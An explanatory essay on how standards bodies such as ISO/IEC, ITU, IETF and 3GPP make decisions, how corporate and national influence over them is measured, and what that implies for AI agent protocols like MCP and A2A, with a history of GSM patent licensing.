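# Who writes the technical standards for AI agents

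## Standards, standards bodies and AI agents

A technical standard is a published specification that lets products from different makers work together or meet a common requirement. For example, one standard sets the dimensions, thickness and corner radius of bank cards, and others cover the contacts and the magnetic strip. Without these standards, paying or withdrawing money abroad would be close to impossible, according to the United States Studies Centre's *Standards Development Organisations in an era of strategic competition* (2024). A protocol is a standard that defines the messages two systems exchange and what each must do on receiving them. When a browser asks for a web page, a protocol determines the form of the request and the replies the server may give.

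An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to choose and carry out actions for a person or organisation. A chatbot that lists restaurants only produces text, whereas an agent that books a table sends requests to other people's systems, may spend money, and commits its user to something. If the agent and the booking system come from different companies, they need a protocol. AI companies wrote the best-known ones. Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in 2024 to connect AI models to tools and data, and Google introduced Agent2Agent (A2A) in 2025 so that agents could pass tasks to each other. The Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, now hosts MCP, and older standards bodies have begun their own work on agents. Who writes these protocols may matter a good deal, since a protocol can settle whether an agent has to ask before it pays. The obvious precedent is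 telecommunications, where companies and governments have contested standards for decades.

### How a proposal becomes a standard

Procedures differ, but most formal standards pass through the same steps. Someone submits a draft, other participants discuss and amend it, a committee or its officers decide, the body publishes the text, and makers implement it.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its electrical counterpart, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), are sister bodies whose members represent countries, and they follow an elaborate version. Under their directives (ISO/IEC, 2026), a new project needs the support of two-thirds of the voting "P-members", the national bodies that have signed up to take part in the relevant committee. Four or five P-members, depending on the committee's size, must also promise experts. A working group then drafts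 the text, and national bodies comment on it until the committee's chair finds consensus. All national bodies vote on the result for twelve weeks, and for another six if the committee has made technical changes since. A project that has not reached this last stage after 36 months lapses unless it gets a single extension of up to a year.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's core protocols, has fewer approval steps. Under the procedure in *The Internet Standards Process* (Bradner, 1996), an author posts a draft publicly for at least two weeks and a working group recommends it. A steering group then announces a "last call", accepts comments from anyone, and decides. A draft revision of *The Internet Standards Process* (Salz and Bradner, 2026) keeps two grades of standard. The lower grade usually requires no working product, while the higher one requires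 significant implementation and successful use.

ISO and IEC standards are voluntary unless a government writes them into regulation, and companies can ignore a poor one. According to the United States Studies Centre, the ISO committee on shipping containers could not agree on a single design in the 1950s and 1960s, so ISO published several, and shipping companies gradually settled on the 20-foot and 40-foot boxes still in use.

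Other specifications come into wide use without any committee. The ISO/IEC definition, as reproduced by the Croatian standards body HZN, limits the word "standard" to a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body". This excludes a great deal of software. In *Standards for AI Governance*, Cihon (2019) pointed to TensorFlow and PyTorch, programming libraries for building AI systems that became industry standards because so many developers used them. Bradner had already recognised in 1996 that the internet community treats some proprietary specifications as standards because they are widely used, and noted that the vendor typically keeps control of them.

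The practical difference between the two routes is who controls changes. A company that owns a popular specification can change it at short notice, and everyone who depends on it must adopt the change or stop using the specification. For this reason, an IETF working group may build on an outside specification only if the original developer hands over change control. MCP and A2A both started as company specifications, so it matters a great deal who can change them now.

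### Who decides

| Body | Who takes part | How it decides |
|---|---|---|
| International Telecommunication Union (ITU) | States, and companies as "Sector Members" | States have the final say on texts with policy or regulatory implications; states and companies approve the rest together |
| ISO and IEC | National standards bodies, which send experts | Two-thirds of P-members' votes in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes against |
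| 3GPP and ETSI | Mainly companies | Members seek agreement and can vote |
| IETF | Individuals, with no formal membership | "Rough consensus", which the working group's chair judges; the steering group approves |
| Open-source foundations | Anyone who contributes to a project, often company staff | Maintainers accept or reject changes under each project's own rules |

The table gives the formal rules, but in practice companies could end up with most of the control over an agent standard, even at the ITU, a United Nations agency with states as members. Under the rules of the ITU (2024), a text on tariffs or numbering, for example, normally goes to member states for consultation, and at least 70 per cent of those replying must agree before a committee may consider approving it. Campos (2022), in a tutorial on ITU procedure, confirms that states have the final decision on such texts. But most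 ITU standards take a fast track, in which a text that draws no substantive comments within four weeks counts as approved. According to the ITU's *Standards approval*, the fast track gives companies and states equal opportunities and has cut average approval time from about four years in the mid-1990s to two months. A committee can also move a text from one track to the other if the states and companies present agree.

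The ISO and IEC voting rule protects minorities more than the two-thirds threshold alone would. If only 30 P-members vote, eight reasoned negative votes block a draft, even if the other 22 members, or 73 per cent, vote in favour. ISO expects members of the working groups that draft standards to act as independent experts, not as national delegates, and many of them work for companies. The United States Studies Centre points out that a multinational could pay for its staff to sit on several countries' delegations at once, and that data on delegates' employers are hard to collect. A count of votes by country would not show that one company had staff on several delegations.

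Companies join 3GPP, the partnership that writes the specifications for mobile networks, through a regional or national partner organisation such as the European body ETSI, under its working procedures (3GPP, 2024). The partners use 3GPP specifications as the basis of their own standards. According to the online guide *Why standards exist, and who writes them*, a delegate from a member company serves as rapporteur for each specification. Members also vote, and Hayes, in *Procedures for the New Age*, describes how 3GPP added electronic ballots to a system that had required in-person voting.

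The IETF rejects voting on principle. Resnick (2014), in *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF*, explains that a chair may declare rough consensus once the group has truly considered an objection and has either answered it or found it too small a problem to stop the work. Chairs sometimes ask each side to hum, to get a sense of the room without counting heads. A hundred people in favour and five against might not amount to rough consensus if the five have raised a technical flaw that nobody has answered. Rough consensus is also possible with five in favour and a hundred against. In theory, a company gains nothing by filling the room with its employees. Resnick wrote the document because more and more IETF decisions looked like votes, and majorities were winning without anyone dealing with the minority's concerns. The method relies heavily on the chair's judgement, though participants can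 appeal.

Open-source projects differ in how their maintainers, the people with the right to accept changes, make decisions. One project may hold votes, while another may let its founder make the final decision. A foundation can own a project's name and host its meetings without making the technical decisions, so knowing that a protocol has a foundation is little help in working out who controls it.

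### MUST, SHOULD and MAY

Much of the argument in any of these bodies is about single words. In normative wording, protocol authors write MUST for a requirement, SHOULD for a recommendation and MAY for an option; ISO and IEC write "shall" instead of MUST. Salz and Bradner apply the same three grades to whole specifications, as "required", "recommended" and "elective", and expect a maker to leave out a recommended specification only when special circumstances justify it.

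If a standard has a rule that an agent MUST get its user's confirmation before paying, a product that pays without asking does not conform, and a customer or regulator can point to the breach. With SHOULD, the maker can skip the confirmation and give a reason, perhaps that users found it annoying. With MAY, the maker can decide whether to ask for confirmation at all. A summary of the protocol could truthfully list confirmation as a feature in all three cases. Even MUST binds only those who choose to conform, and people can rely on it only if some test or inspection checks for conformance.

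### One booking, message by message

The IETF's *Agentic AI communications* (2026), a post giving one participant's views on what needs standardising, uses the example of a visitor to Shenzhen who wants dinner. The booking, with a few details added here, works as follows.

1. The visitor asks an agent for a good restaurant. The post's author sees little need for a standard here, because each product deals with its own user in its own way.
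2. The agent consults a map service and a restaurant listing. These are agent-to-tool messages, and they need a common way for a tool to describe what it does and for the agent to call it.
3. The visitor picks a place, and the agent looks for whoever handles its reservations. That turns out to be another agent, from a company such as OpenTable. Both sides need a rule for discovery: how agents make themselves and their abilities known, and how one checks that the other is genuine.
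4. The first agent hands over the task. This agent-to-agent message needs an agreed form, and a rule on how much context travels with it. The booking agent has to know the size of the party but has no need of the whole conversation.
5. The booking agent asks for the visitor's credentials. A shared rule has to fix what each agent may do in the visitor's name, for how long, and what the other company may learn.
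6. The only free table is two weeks after the visitor's meeting ends. The agents need a way to put the choice back to the visitor, and a way to call off the task on both sides.
7. If the restaurant charges for the reservation, the visitor has to confirm the payment, and the card issuer may want its own security check. The agents need a rule on who confirms what, and a record that it happened.

The post raises the problem of prompt fatigue, in which people who get too many approval requests stop reading them. A rule that requires the visitor to approve every small decision could therefore leave the visitor with less real control than one that requires approval only once, before the payment.

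A protocol can also let agents work together reliably without settling harder questions such as authorisation and liability. Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics*, observe that describing a tool and how to call it does not guarantee that a particular call is authorised or safe. They also note that agents can cooperate without disclosing their plans, tools or instructions. Companies like this because it protects their methods, but it makes it harder to find out what went wrong and who is liable. In the Shenzhen case, shared rules for tools, discovery and task messages might be enough to book the table, while each company handles consent, limits and records itself. It is up to the people writing the protocol to decide whether it should cover those matters too.

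### The argument from telecommunications

The case for worrying about who those authors are has four premises:

1. Participation in standards work is concentrated in a few companies or countries.
2. Heavy participants shape the text.
3. The text fixes values that are hard to change later.
4. Agent protocols resemble telecommunications protocols in these respects.

If all four premises are true, the companies and governments that draft agent protocols today will determine how much control people have over agents for years to come. If any premise is false, this conclusion is unsupported. Each premise requires a different kind of evidence.

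The first premise is the easiest to measure. The United States Studies Centre cites a dataset in which Chinese companies' share of annual contributions to telecommunications standards at the ITU rose from 4 per cent in 2002 to 55 per cent in 2021. But a contribution is a document proposing or changing text, and it may not be adopted, so the second premise needs separate evidence. ITU participants complained that dozens of low-quality proposals were swamping committees, and the Centre cautions that a small, driven team can achieve more than a large, disorganised one.

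On the third, a standard imposes switching costs on anyone who has built something else, and standards bodies make allowance for products already in use. Bradner's procedure, for example, lets the IETF keep an old standard in force beside its replacement to accommodate such products. Yet standards are voluntary, committees revise them, and in the container case users chose among the options a committee gave them. Lock-in, the difficulty of leaving a standard once many others depend on it, therefore has to be shown case by case. Showing that a technical choice is hard to reverse also doesn't establish that the choice carried a value, such as privacy or a person's right to refuse.

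The evidence for the fourth premise covers the shortest period. Cihon warned in 2019 that AI standards might become as contentious as those in telecommunications, and found the leading AI laboratories conspicuously absent from the standards bodies. Several of those companies have since written agent protocols outside the bodies where the telecommunications disputes took place. An agent's maker can often add a second protocol with a software update, which is cheaper than adding one across a mobile operator's thousands of masts. That advantage shrinks if most tools and booking services come to support only one protocol.

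## Measuring participation, concentration and influence

Standards bodies usually keep good records of who attended meetings and what each participant submitted, but much poorer records of why one text was chosen over another. Researchers can therefore measure concentration fairly well, but they have to infer influence, meaning the difference a participant makes to the final text or its adoption.

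| Count | What it records | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Attendance | People, or hours, in meetings | Whether anyone spoke, and work between meetings |
| Contributions | Documents submitted | Their importance, and how many are revisions of one idea |
| Accepted contributions | Documents the group approved | Proposals a company never made because it expected to lose |
| Authorship | Names on the published text | Reviewers who got the text changed |
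| Chairs | Who runs each group | What they do with the position |
| Votes | Formal support and opposition | Anything settled without a vote |

Counts of documents and emails can mislead. When someone objects to a 3GPP document, its author revises and resubmits it, sometimes several times, so a company whose drafts keep drawing objections can end up with more contributions than one whose first draft is accepted. At the IETF, the working group on QUIC, a protocol for web traffic, moved most of its discussion from email to the code-hosting site GitHub. *Characterising the IETF Through the Lens of RFC Deployment* (McQuistin, Karan and colleagues, 2021) points out that email counts understate how much discussion such groups have.

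### Two measures of concentration

The top-four share is the combined share of the four largest participants. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which competition authorities also use for markets, is the sum of every participant's squared share:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The index equals 1 if one participant does everything, and 1/n if n participants have equal shares. Because the index squares each share, it gives disproportionate weight to large participants and almost none to small ones.

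Suppose five firms submit 3, 3, 2, 1 and 1 of the ten contributions a committee receives. The top-four share is 90 per cent, and the HHI is 0.09 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.24. Dividing 1 by the HHI gives the number of firms with equal shares that would produce the same HHI, here about four.

If A and B come from the same country and the other three firms each come from a different one, the country shares are 60, 20, 10 and 10 per cent. The HHI rises to 0.42, equivalent to between two and three equal-sized countries. The top-four share becomes 100 per cent, but only because there are four countries.

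Both calculations use the same ten documents. The country figure is more useful if a government directs both A and B, but the company figure is more useful if they are rivals with competing designs, because grouping them by country would wrongly treat them as a bloc.

### Who takes part in 3GPP

*Unpacking 3GPP standards* (Baron, Gupta and Roberts, 2015) presents the most detailed public dataset on 3GPP, and Baron and Gupta (2018) published a journal article on it under the same title. Gupta and Roberts worked at Qualcomm, one of the most active participants in 3GPP, but the data come from 3GPP's public files, so others can check them.

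The dataset has 301,316 contributions from 2005 to 2013, with the company identified for 89 per cent of them. Of the 492 companies that attended at least one meeting, nine submitted 60 per cent of all contributions, while 161 submitted none. The distribution is very skewed, but we cannot tell from these figures how far ahead any single company was. If the nine had equal shares, the HHI could be as low as about 0.04. If one of them had 40 per cent and the other eight shared the remaining 20, it would be above 0.16.

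Concentration also varies by subject. The ten most active companies in each working group submitted 47 per cent of the documents in SA1, which deals with service requirements, 71 per cent in the security group SA3, and 79 per cent in CT4, one of the core network groups. These figures are more useful than the total for 3GPP because the working groups do most of the technical drafting. A company with a small role in 3GPP overall could still be one of the two or three most important in the security group.

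Membership is much more widely spread. In 2014, Baron and colleagues counted 279 parent organisations headquartered in 37 countries. The United States had 18 per cent of them, France and the United Kingdom 10 per cent each, Germany 9 per cent and Japan 8 per cent. By October 2023, according to the trade publication PYMNTS, companies headquartered in Europe made up 38 per cent of members, those in North America 22 per cent, China 16 per cent and India 9 per cent. Membership is weak evidence of activity, since joining often costs much less than sending engineers to meetings around the world.

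The public data on contributions end before 3GPP began writing 5G specifications. ABI Research's *3GPP Contribution and Rapporteur Analytics Market Data Overview* covers 5G, with rankings up to the fourth quarter of 2024, but it is a commercial product. Policymakers who quote recent contribution shares therefore often rely on figures that outsiders cannot easily check.

The evidence on leadership posts is better. Baron and Kanevskaia (2021), in *Competition for Leadership Positions in Standards Development Organizations*, collected attendance and chair records from 3GPP for 1999 to early 2019 and from the IETF for 1994 to 2019. They counted vice-chairs as chairs and identified the five companies with the highest overall attendance: Cisco, Ericsson, Huawei, Nokia and Qualcomm. The table gives their percentages for 2014 to 2017, the last years with complete data from both bodies.

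| Share of people, 2014–2017 | 3GPP attendees | 3GPP chairs | IETF attendees | IETF chairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five most active companies | 25% | 45% | 15% | 32% |
| Twenty most active companies | 52% | 82% | 20% | 37% |
| Living in Europe | 34% | 59% | 25% | 30% |
| Living in North America | 24% | 17% | 38% | 61% |
| Living in China | 19% | 8% | 9% | 4% |
| Living in Japan | 8% | 10% | 6% | 1% |
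| Living in South Korea | 8% | 1% | 3% | 0% |

In both bodies, large companies had a bigger share of chairs than of attendees, and people living in China had a smaller share. But the regional rows show where people lived, which Baron and Kanevskaia worked out largely from phone numbers, attendees' own statements and patent records. A Huawei engineer based in Munich counts as European, so the table cannot show how many chairs worked for Chinese companies, which a government worried about state direction would want to know.

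### Who writes the IETF's documents

The IETF publishes its standards and some other documents in a numbered series called RFCs. McQuistin and colleagues found that between 2001 and 2020 the share of RFC authors from North America fell from 75 to 44 per cent, while Europe's rose from 17 to 40 per cent and Asia's from 6 to 14 per cent. On these figures, the HHI by continent fell from about 0.60 to 0.37.

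Concentration by company, by contrast, seems to have risen. The ten largest employers of authors accounted for 25.6 per cent of authors in 2001 and 35.4 per cent in 2020. Cisco was the largest in every year and employed about 12 per cent in 2020. Huawei had 7.1 per cent that year, down from a peak of 9.7 per cent in 2018, and Google had 3.8 per cent. The IETF would have appeared to be opening up if measured only by geography, because its authors became more international while a few multinationals employed a growing share of them.

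The rise in corporate concentration is uncertain for two reasons. First, the ten companies appear to be a fixed list for the whole period, and it includes Google, which had no authors in the data before 2006. The ten largest employers of 2001 probably had a combined share above 25.6 per cent, so the real increase may have been smaller. Second, employers are missing for about a fifth of authors. If the percentages cover only authors with a known employer, and a fifth were missing in each year, the ten companies' share of all authors could have been from 20 to 40 per cent in 2001 and from 28 to 48 per cent in 2020. The extremes are unlikely, but the ranges overlap a good deal.

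More recent research on the IETF has reached similar conclusions. *An Empirical Analysis of the Internet Engineering Task Force with Computational Methods* (Perkins, 2024) summarises several studies and reports that a small number of organisations employ a growing share of the most prolific authors. The best-connected 10 per cent of participants send 60 per cent of the emails. When researchers removed that 10 per cent from the network of who writes to whom, the largest connected group in the data for 2000 shrank to 30 per cent of its original size, but more of the network stayed connected in later years. Perkins concludes that a small group still dominates even though the community as a whole is better connected.

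Authors mostly write with colleagues from their own company. One striking exception is that employees of Cisco and Huawei, an American and a Chinese company that compete in network equipment, often write together. Adding up contributions by country would put these co-authors on opposite sides.

### How participants gain influence

A company can have a lot of influence without submitting much, most visibly through the chair. In a 3GPP working group, the chair decides which documents a meeting will discuss, lets members object, and decides whether there is consensus or a vote is needed. Members can appeal, but few groups could function if they appealed often. Disputes about chairs have reached the courts, and in *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982) the standards body itself was liable under US antitrust law.

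IETF chairs have similar discretion. Area directors, who each oversee a number of working groups, appoint all of these chairs. According to *Temporal Network Analysis of Email Communication Patterns in a Long Standing Hierarchy* (2023), area directors make up less than 1 per cent of active participants, so a simple headcount would give them almost no weight.

To find out whether companies get these positions because of their size, Baron and Kanevskaia tried to separate the employer's effect from the individual's. They first compared people who became chairs with others who had attended the same group in the previous year. Experience was a strong predictor in both bodies. In 3GPP, chairs had been to about 113 meetings on average, compared with 57 for other attendees. They then followed people who changed employers, including people whose company was bought or sold, which an engineer rarely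 causes. If the same engineer becomes more likely to get a chair after joining Ericsson or Cisco, the employer is probably the reason.

Working for one of the top five companies had no consistent effect at 3GPP. At the IETF it raised the chances, although the evidence from the analysis of mergers and sales was fairly weak (significant only at the 10 per cent level). One might expect the reverse, because 3GPP delegates openly represent companies, while IETF participants are supposed to speak for themselves. A possible explanation is that 3GPP, unlike the IETF, has a rule that a group's chair and vice-chairs should come from different regions and corporate groups if enough candidates are available.

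I would not read the 3GPP result as proof that corporate resources are unimportant there, however much the statistics favour individual merit.

An engineer can attend a hundred meetings only if somebody pays for the travel and time. Baron and Kanevskaia acknowledge that they cannot separate an engineer's ability from experience that an employer paid for.

Control of the agenda matters because meetings run out of time. In Baron and colleagues' data, 15 per cent of contributions, or 44,610 documents, went undiscussed, usually for that reason. A chair can delay a document without rejecting it by putting it near the end of a long list. A company can also crowd out its rivals by submitting many documents, even if none of them are accepted.

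Much of the bargaining happens before the formal meeting. A new 3GPP feature needs at least four supporting members, so its sponsors have to find allies in advance. *Clubs and Standards* (Leiponen 2005) describes how 3GPP members formed and joined dozens of outside industry groups, or "clubs". There they could build support for a proposal, settle the main trade-offs with other large companies, and bring 3GPP a polished text. This made 3GPP faster, but it may also have meant that small companies saw proposals too late to gather support for starting again. In those cases, the official record would show a quick, uncontested approval.

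Working code can have a similar effect. A company with a working product can show that its design is practical while its rivals are still describing theirs. If customers already use the product, the group can also see what changing the design would disrupt. But the evidence that working products sway committees is mixed. In an early study of standards committees, which Leiponen summarises, Weiss and Sirbu (1990) found that a technology was more likely to be adopted if its sponsors were large and submitted many contributions. Neither the number of products already in use nor technical superiority seemed to make a significant difference.

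Finally, participants can block contributions. Any member at a 3GPP meeting may object to a contribution, and its author then has to work with the objector on a revision. If they cannot agree, the chair can call a vote, and the contribution needs 71 per cent to pass. With 100 votes cast, 30 are enough to stop it. A company that objects effectively would have considerable influence over the text without submitting any contributions. Each member organisation has one vote, and the membership lists that Baron and colleagues collected have separate entries for several Vodafone subsidiaries. Counting parent companies could therefore understate a group's voting strength.

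### Alliances and contributions

Leiponen's 2005 study found that companies with many connections through outside groups were more influential in 3GPP, even after allowing for size, patents and private alliances. But it compared companies over a single period, so it could not show that the connections caused the influence. Successful companies might simply join more groups.

Leiponen (2008), in *Competing Through Cooperation*, tackled this problem by following companies over time and using two events as natural experiments: a merger of industry consortia and the entry of Asian firms. A merger suddenly gives a company new contacts that it did not choose one by one. If its activity in 3GPP then changes more than that of unaffected companies, the new contacts are a more plausible cause than some lasting strength of the company.

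The study found that taking part in consortia increased companies' contributions to new 3GPP specifications. Connections made there also helped companies with change requests, proposals to amend existing specifications. *Competing through cooperation* (Leiponen, 2006), an earlier version of the study, describes a sequence in which consortia lead to more contributions, and a company that has become central in the technical committees can then influence the outcome further through change requests.

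The result on change requests is a closer measure of influence than the result on contributions, because engineers learn things in consortia and may contribute more simply because they have more to say. Leiponen also found that most 3GPP members did not join working groups to influence the outcome, and were probably there to learn about the technology and the direction of the market. These companies may prefer any workable standard to a long fight over the best one. A low contribution count is therefore poor evidence that a company has been shut out.

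### Commercial interests and delay

*Standard Setting Committees* (Simcoe, 2012) examines influence as the power to delay standards. It links a slowdown in IETF standard setting between 1993 and 2003 to conflicts over who would gain as the internet became commercial. The model and estimates below come from an earlier draft with the same title (Simcoe, 2010).

In the model, each company on a committee backs its own design. Designs can improve from one round to the next, and in each round the company with the best design proposes it as the standard. Everyone has to agree, so the proposer may offer concessions, such as a technical compromise or cheaper licences. A company on the losing side accepts if

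π + γb ≥ βV

Here π is what the company earns under its rival's standard, b is what the proposer gives up by making the concession, and γ is the fraction of b that reaches the company as a benefit. On the other side, V is what the company can expect from continuing to bargain, and β reduces V to account for the wait.

Suppose continuing to bargain is worth 10 to each of five companies. If they adopt the best design now, its sponsor earns 30 and the other four earn 7 each. The total is 58, compared with 50 from further bargaining, so they ought to settle. Each of the four needs another 3 to agree. If concessions pass on their full value (γ = 1), the sponsor gives up 12, keeps 18 and has a deal. If half the value is lost (γ = 0.5), the sponsor has to give up 6 for each company, or 24 in all. It would keep only 6, less than the 10 it expects from waiting, so the talks continue. In the model,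 delay becomes excessive only when companies gain from having their own design chosen and concessions also lose some of their value.

To test this, Simcoe measured commercial interest with the "suit-to-beard" ratio, the balance between commercial and academic participants in a working group, judged by their email addresses. Simcoe then compared standards with IETF documents that publish ideas without endorsing them as standards. These go through the same publication process, often in the same working group, but companies have less reason to fight over them. If commercial participation slowed standards more than it slowed these other documents, the likely cause was conflict rather than a busy editor or a slow committee.

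Each additional percentage point of private-sector participation added 7.8 days to the time a standard took. This participation grew by 30 percentage points during the 1990s, adding about eight months to a typical standard. Submissions from academic and non-profit authors took three to six months longer, perhaps because these authors were less able or willing to make concessions.

The comparison group makes this stronger evidence than a simple correlation, but other explanations are still possible. Companies may send more people to groups whose standards are unusually hard to design, and that difficulty might not affect the documents in the comparison group. We also can't tell from a delay whose text was adopted. The IETF has slowed down further since then. McQuistin and colleagues found that the median time from first draft to publication rose from 469 days in 2001 to 1,170 in 2020. Documents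 had not become longer, and none of the measures of complexity in their study was strongly related to the time taken. Commercial conflict could be part of the reason, but nobody has repeated Simcoe's test on the later years.

### From counts to control

Suppose a company submits 30 per cent of a group's documents and accounts for 35 per cent of those the group accepts. The company may be steering the group, but it may also have better engineers than its rivals or have divided its work into many small documents.

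There is good reason to suspect that some contributions are padding. The United States Studies Centre reports that the Chinese state has offered companies tax credits or subsidies according to how many experts they send or how many proposals they submit. Payment per proposal encourages companies to submit more, which would raise the count even if no standard changed. Counting only accepted contributions helps, since 3GPP groups approved just 27 per cent of the documents in Baron and colleagues' data. But an accepted correction still counts for as much as an accepted design, and more than half of all change requests were classified as essential corrections. The committees that make the final decision on change requests agreed to 52 per cent and rejected only 2 per cent, with most of the rest revised, postponed or withdrawn. The working groups have already dealt with many of the disagreements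 by that stage, so a high acceptance rate there is little evidence of who prevailed.

Unclear affiliations are a separate problem. Consultants made up about 2 per cent of IETF authors in 2020, and the word "consultant" does not identify the client. The figures also depend on how researchers treat mergers and subsidiaries. McQuistin and colleagues counted Huawei and its US affiliate Futurewei as one company, which makes sense for studying who pays but gives a higher HHI than listing them separately. Nine companies made 60 per cent of 3GPP contributions, and resolving these problems would not make that distribution even. It could easily change the order of two companies a point or two apart, which matters because companies and governments like to quote such rankings.

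The hardest problem is accounting for ability. A company that invests heavily in research will probably have more to propose, and its proposals will more often be good, so it will contribute more and win more even if every committee is fair. The same applies to countries. The United States Studies Centre found that China had become the most active participant in ISO and IEC, and that its leadership positions in their technical committees had increased between five and 17 times. But when the Centre compared participation with several indicators of innovation, it found that China's rise mostly reflected its economic growth and innovative output, while European countries participated more than their output would predict. It concluded that any capture of these bodies was not yet apparent. Innovative output is hard to measure, but comparing participation with it is better than assuming that every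 country would normally have an equal share.

A majority of votes may give less control than it seems to. In *Standard Setting Organizations and Standard Essential Patents*, Spulber (2016) uses a theoretical model to argue that voting power and market power offset each other. If there are many equipment makers and only a few network operators, the makers can outvote the operators, but they need the operators as customers and so have little reason to vote for a standard the operators will not buy. In the model, members vote unanimously for the efficient standard. That seems optimistic given the delays Simcoe measured, but Spulber is right that a participant with few votes may still have influence through its market power.

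Researchers could get better evidence by having outside engineers rate competing proposals without knowing who wrote them. If a company's proposals won more often than others with the same rating, ability would not fully explain its success. 3GPP chairs serve two-year terms, normally no more than two, so researchers could also compare how a company's documents fared before, during and after its employee's time as chair. A success rate that rose during that time and fell afterward would suggest that holding the chair helped, since the end of a term does not change the ability of the company's engineers.

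Researchers could detect padding by tracing individual sentences from proposals into the published standard, giving extra weight to changes in words such as MUST and SHOULD. A company that submitted many documents but saw little of their text survive would have participated without much influence. To detect blocking, researchers would need the minutes of meetings, which in 3GPP often record the discussion of a contribution in detail. Private agreements may be detectable only through interviews, or by comparing drafts that circulated in an outside consortium with what its members later submitted.

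Some of this should be easier for agent protocols that companies develop in public code repositories, because a repository records each proposed change, the comments on it and who accepted it. Researchers could see, for example, who proposed weakening a confirmation rule from MUST to SHOULD, who objected, and which maintainer approved the change. They would still need to find out whether the companies involved had agreed on the change before anyone posted it.

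## Corporate concentration and the mobile phone market

A company that gets its design into a standard may also hold a patent on that design. Everyone who implements the standard must then license the patent or infringe it, even if the company submitted few documents and the committee chose the design on merit. Lawyers call this a standard-essential patent. The classic example of how companies use such patents comes from GSM, the second-generation (2G) mobile standard that European operators and manufacturers began developing in the 1980s.

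### Who could enter the GSM market

Bekkers, Duysters and Verspagen (2002), in *Intellectual property rights, strategic technology agreements and market structure*, studied how patents shaped the GSM industry. According to the working paper behind the article (2000), GSM's designers paid a lot of attention to patents, mainly so that no single owner could hamper or block the standard. Even so, Bekkers and West (2006), in *The effect of strategic patenting on cumulative innovation in UMTS standardization*, counted 140 essential GSM patents, belonging to 23 owners, six years after the first stable specification.

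Motorola, an American company, had the largest portfolio of GSM patents. The operators wanted suppliers to accept patent terms that would keep the market open, but Motorola refused. It preferred to cross-license with a few companies whose patents it needed. In a cross-licence, each side lets the other use its patents, and one side may pay the other to cover a difference in value. Ericsson, Nokia, Siemens and Alcatel had patents or technology to trade, and together with Motorola they came to dominate sales of GSM equipment.

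Suppose five companies each charge 2 per cent of a phone's price for their patents. The charges between them roughly cancel out, so each pays close to nothing. A sixth company with no patents owes 2 per cent to each of them, or 10 per cent in all, and must negotiate five separate licences before it can safely sell a phone. With a margin of 8 per cent before royalties, it would lose money even if it built phones as cheaply as the others. Bekkers and West put the total royalty on GSM at anywhere from zero to 13 per cent, as one would expect if some companies traded patents while others paid cash.

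Motorola could therefore largely control who entered the early GSM market. But the five leaders had other advantages. Ericsson, Siemens and Alcatel had long sold telephone exchanges to Europe's state-owned operators and would probably have won much of the GSM business without any patents.

### Fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms

ETSI, the European standards body that took over work on GSM, adopted a patent policy in 1994, when GSM phones were already on sale. Under the policy, ETSI asks owners of essential patents to promise in writing to license them on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory (FRAND) terms. ETSI's *SR 000 314 V1.4.1* (1999) lists the patents that owners had told ETSI were essential or potentially essential. Except where noted, the owners had promised to license them on those terms.

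An owner who has made this promise cannot simply refuse to license a willing newcomer, or charge one phone maker several times as much as a similar one. But the owner may require a licence to the newcomer's own essential patents in return, so cross-licensing continued under the policy. The promise also does not set the price of a licence.

Courts and negotiators mostly use two methods to set a patent royalty, as LexisNexis' *Who Is Leading the 5G Patent Race?* (2026) explains. The comparable-licence method starts from what other companies have paid and adjusts for differences between the portfolios, although many licences are secret. The top-down method starts from a total royalty for the whole standard and gives each patent owner a share. If the total is 10 per cent of the price of a $200 phone, an owner with 8 per cent of the patents gets $1.60. If the total is 5 per cent, the owner gets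 80 cents. If many of the other companies' patents are not essential and the owner's real share is 12 per cent, the owner gets $2.40 at the higher total, so two honest experts could differ by a factor of three.

Estimates of total patent royalties on mobile phones vary. Cornell University's *Patent Battles Slow Smartphone Innovation, Inflate Consumer Costs* (2012) put royalties at about 13 per cent of the price of a 3G handset and called them a high barrier for start-ups. The consultancy WiseHarbor, working largely from licensors' audited accounts, concluded that patent owners collected at most about $20 billion a year, or about 5 per cent of handset revenue. Both estimates could be right, because accounts record cash and companies with cross-licences pay each other little, so the average understates what a company with no patents would owe.

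Published asking prices are just as open to argument. EqualOcean's *Huawei 'Strikes Back'* compared the 5G royalty rates that patent owners had announced by 2021. Huawei planned to charge at most $2.50 per phone and Ericsson up to $5. Qualcomm, the American chip designer, wanted 2.275 to 5 per cent of the phone's price, or $9.10 to $20 on a $400 phone.

Courts can decide whether a patent is valid and whether a phone uses it. They can also set a royalty and ban sales if the maker will not pay. In *Unwired Planet v Huawei* (2017), an English court set the terms of a licence and backed them with an injunction. A judgment published by The National Archives records that Huawei's lawyer objected that the licence would expire in 2020 while one of the patents ran until 2028, so the threat of a sales ban would distort the next negotiation. A court can set a royalty for a few years, but the companies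 then have to negotiate again.

Competition law limits the use of such threats. Huawei had asked a German court to stop ZTE, another Chinese manufacturer, from using one of its 4G patents after talks on royalties failed (PYMNTS, 2015). In that case, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2015 that an owner who has made a FRAND promise must warn the other company and make a specific written offer before seeking an injunction, and that the other company must respond promptly and in good faith. In 2014, the European Commission had found that Motorola abused its position by enforcing a German injunction against Apple over a patent on GPRS, the data service added to GSM. Apple had already agreed to let a court set the royalty.

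No court can settle the matter for everyone. LexisNexis describes British and Chinese courts that set worldwide rates, and European courts that issue orders to protect their jurisdiction from foreign courts. Patent owners and phone makers prefer whichever court they expect to favour them. A ruling also comes too late for a company that decided not to enter the market in the early 1990s because of the cost of GSM licences.

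### Patent ownership after GSM

UMTS, the third-generation successor to GSM, had 1,227 essential patents and at least 73 owners at the same age. Those 73 owners form 2,628 possible pairs, each of which might need an agreement. A patent pool, in which owners offer their patents together under one licence, would have avoided most of that negotiation. But Bekkers and West found that only seven of the 73 had joined the UMTS pool, including just one of the ten largest.

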